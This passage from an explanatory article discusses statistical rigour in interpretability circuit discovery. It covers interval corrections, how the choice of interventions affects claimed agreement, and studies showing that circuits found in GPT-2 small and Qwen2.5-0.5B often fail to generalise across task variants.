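Choosing the best of many components still requires a correction. The simplest divides the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. For GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, this would widen the fixed-size margin after 2,000 tests from 0.030 to about 0.047. Asiaee recommends reporting both the plain estimates and the corrected intervals.

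For the name-completion task, the method took 102 tests to show that restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovers, on average, at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, and 110 tests to show the same for a circuit of three heads. All five circuits that Asiaee compared recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent, so we can't tell from even these precise estimates which of them the model normally uses. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating an effect reliably from identifying the mechanism. A patch that opens a dormant path could pass too, if its effect is large and consistent.

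The choice of interventions can matter more than the width of the interval. The simplified image classifier that needed only 64 tests kept half of the units in one layer. When each unit's value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped for one from another image, the simplified classifier gave the same answer as the original 99.0 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, agreement fell to 68.9 per cent. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that the simplified version "matches" the original has to specify the swaps.

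### A fresh split and a new kind of prompt

Splitting a set of prompts at random keeps the experimenter from reporting results on the same prompts used for selection. Both halves still contain the same kinds of prompt, so the split doesn't test whether the mechanism operates on other kinds. To test that, the experimenter has to hold back something the mechanism supposedly doesn't depend on, such as particular names, relations, templates or partner skills.

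*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits found on one variant of a task also worked on other variants of the same task. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 held-out prompts for testing it. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant's held-out prompts. In another 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in the remaining seven, neither did. A circuit can therefore pass on 200 new prompts from its own variant and fail on a variant that a person would consider the same task.

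*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". The important connections differed between sentence templates. Because the number of possible templates is practically unlimited, the paper suggests that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also studied agreement and found a circuit that worked with new subjects, new verbs and most changes to the sentence, but failed with an adverb before the verb. Activations from more complicated templates also worked in the simplest one, but those from the simplest did not work in the others. The two papers measure different things, since circuits can overlap only partly and still share the components that control the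 verb. The failure with the adverb limits the claim, and testing on a random split of the original sentences would not have revealed this limit.

Retraining a digit skill to work with some skills did little to help it work with others. The researchers tried to repair failed pairs on Qwen2.5-0.5B by retraining the second skill with 256 examples for each training pair. The repaired skills were 90.4 per cent accurate in the pairs used for the repair. When the first skill was one that the repair had not included, accuracy was 10.4 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent without repair.
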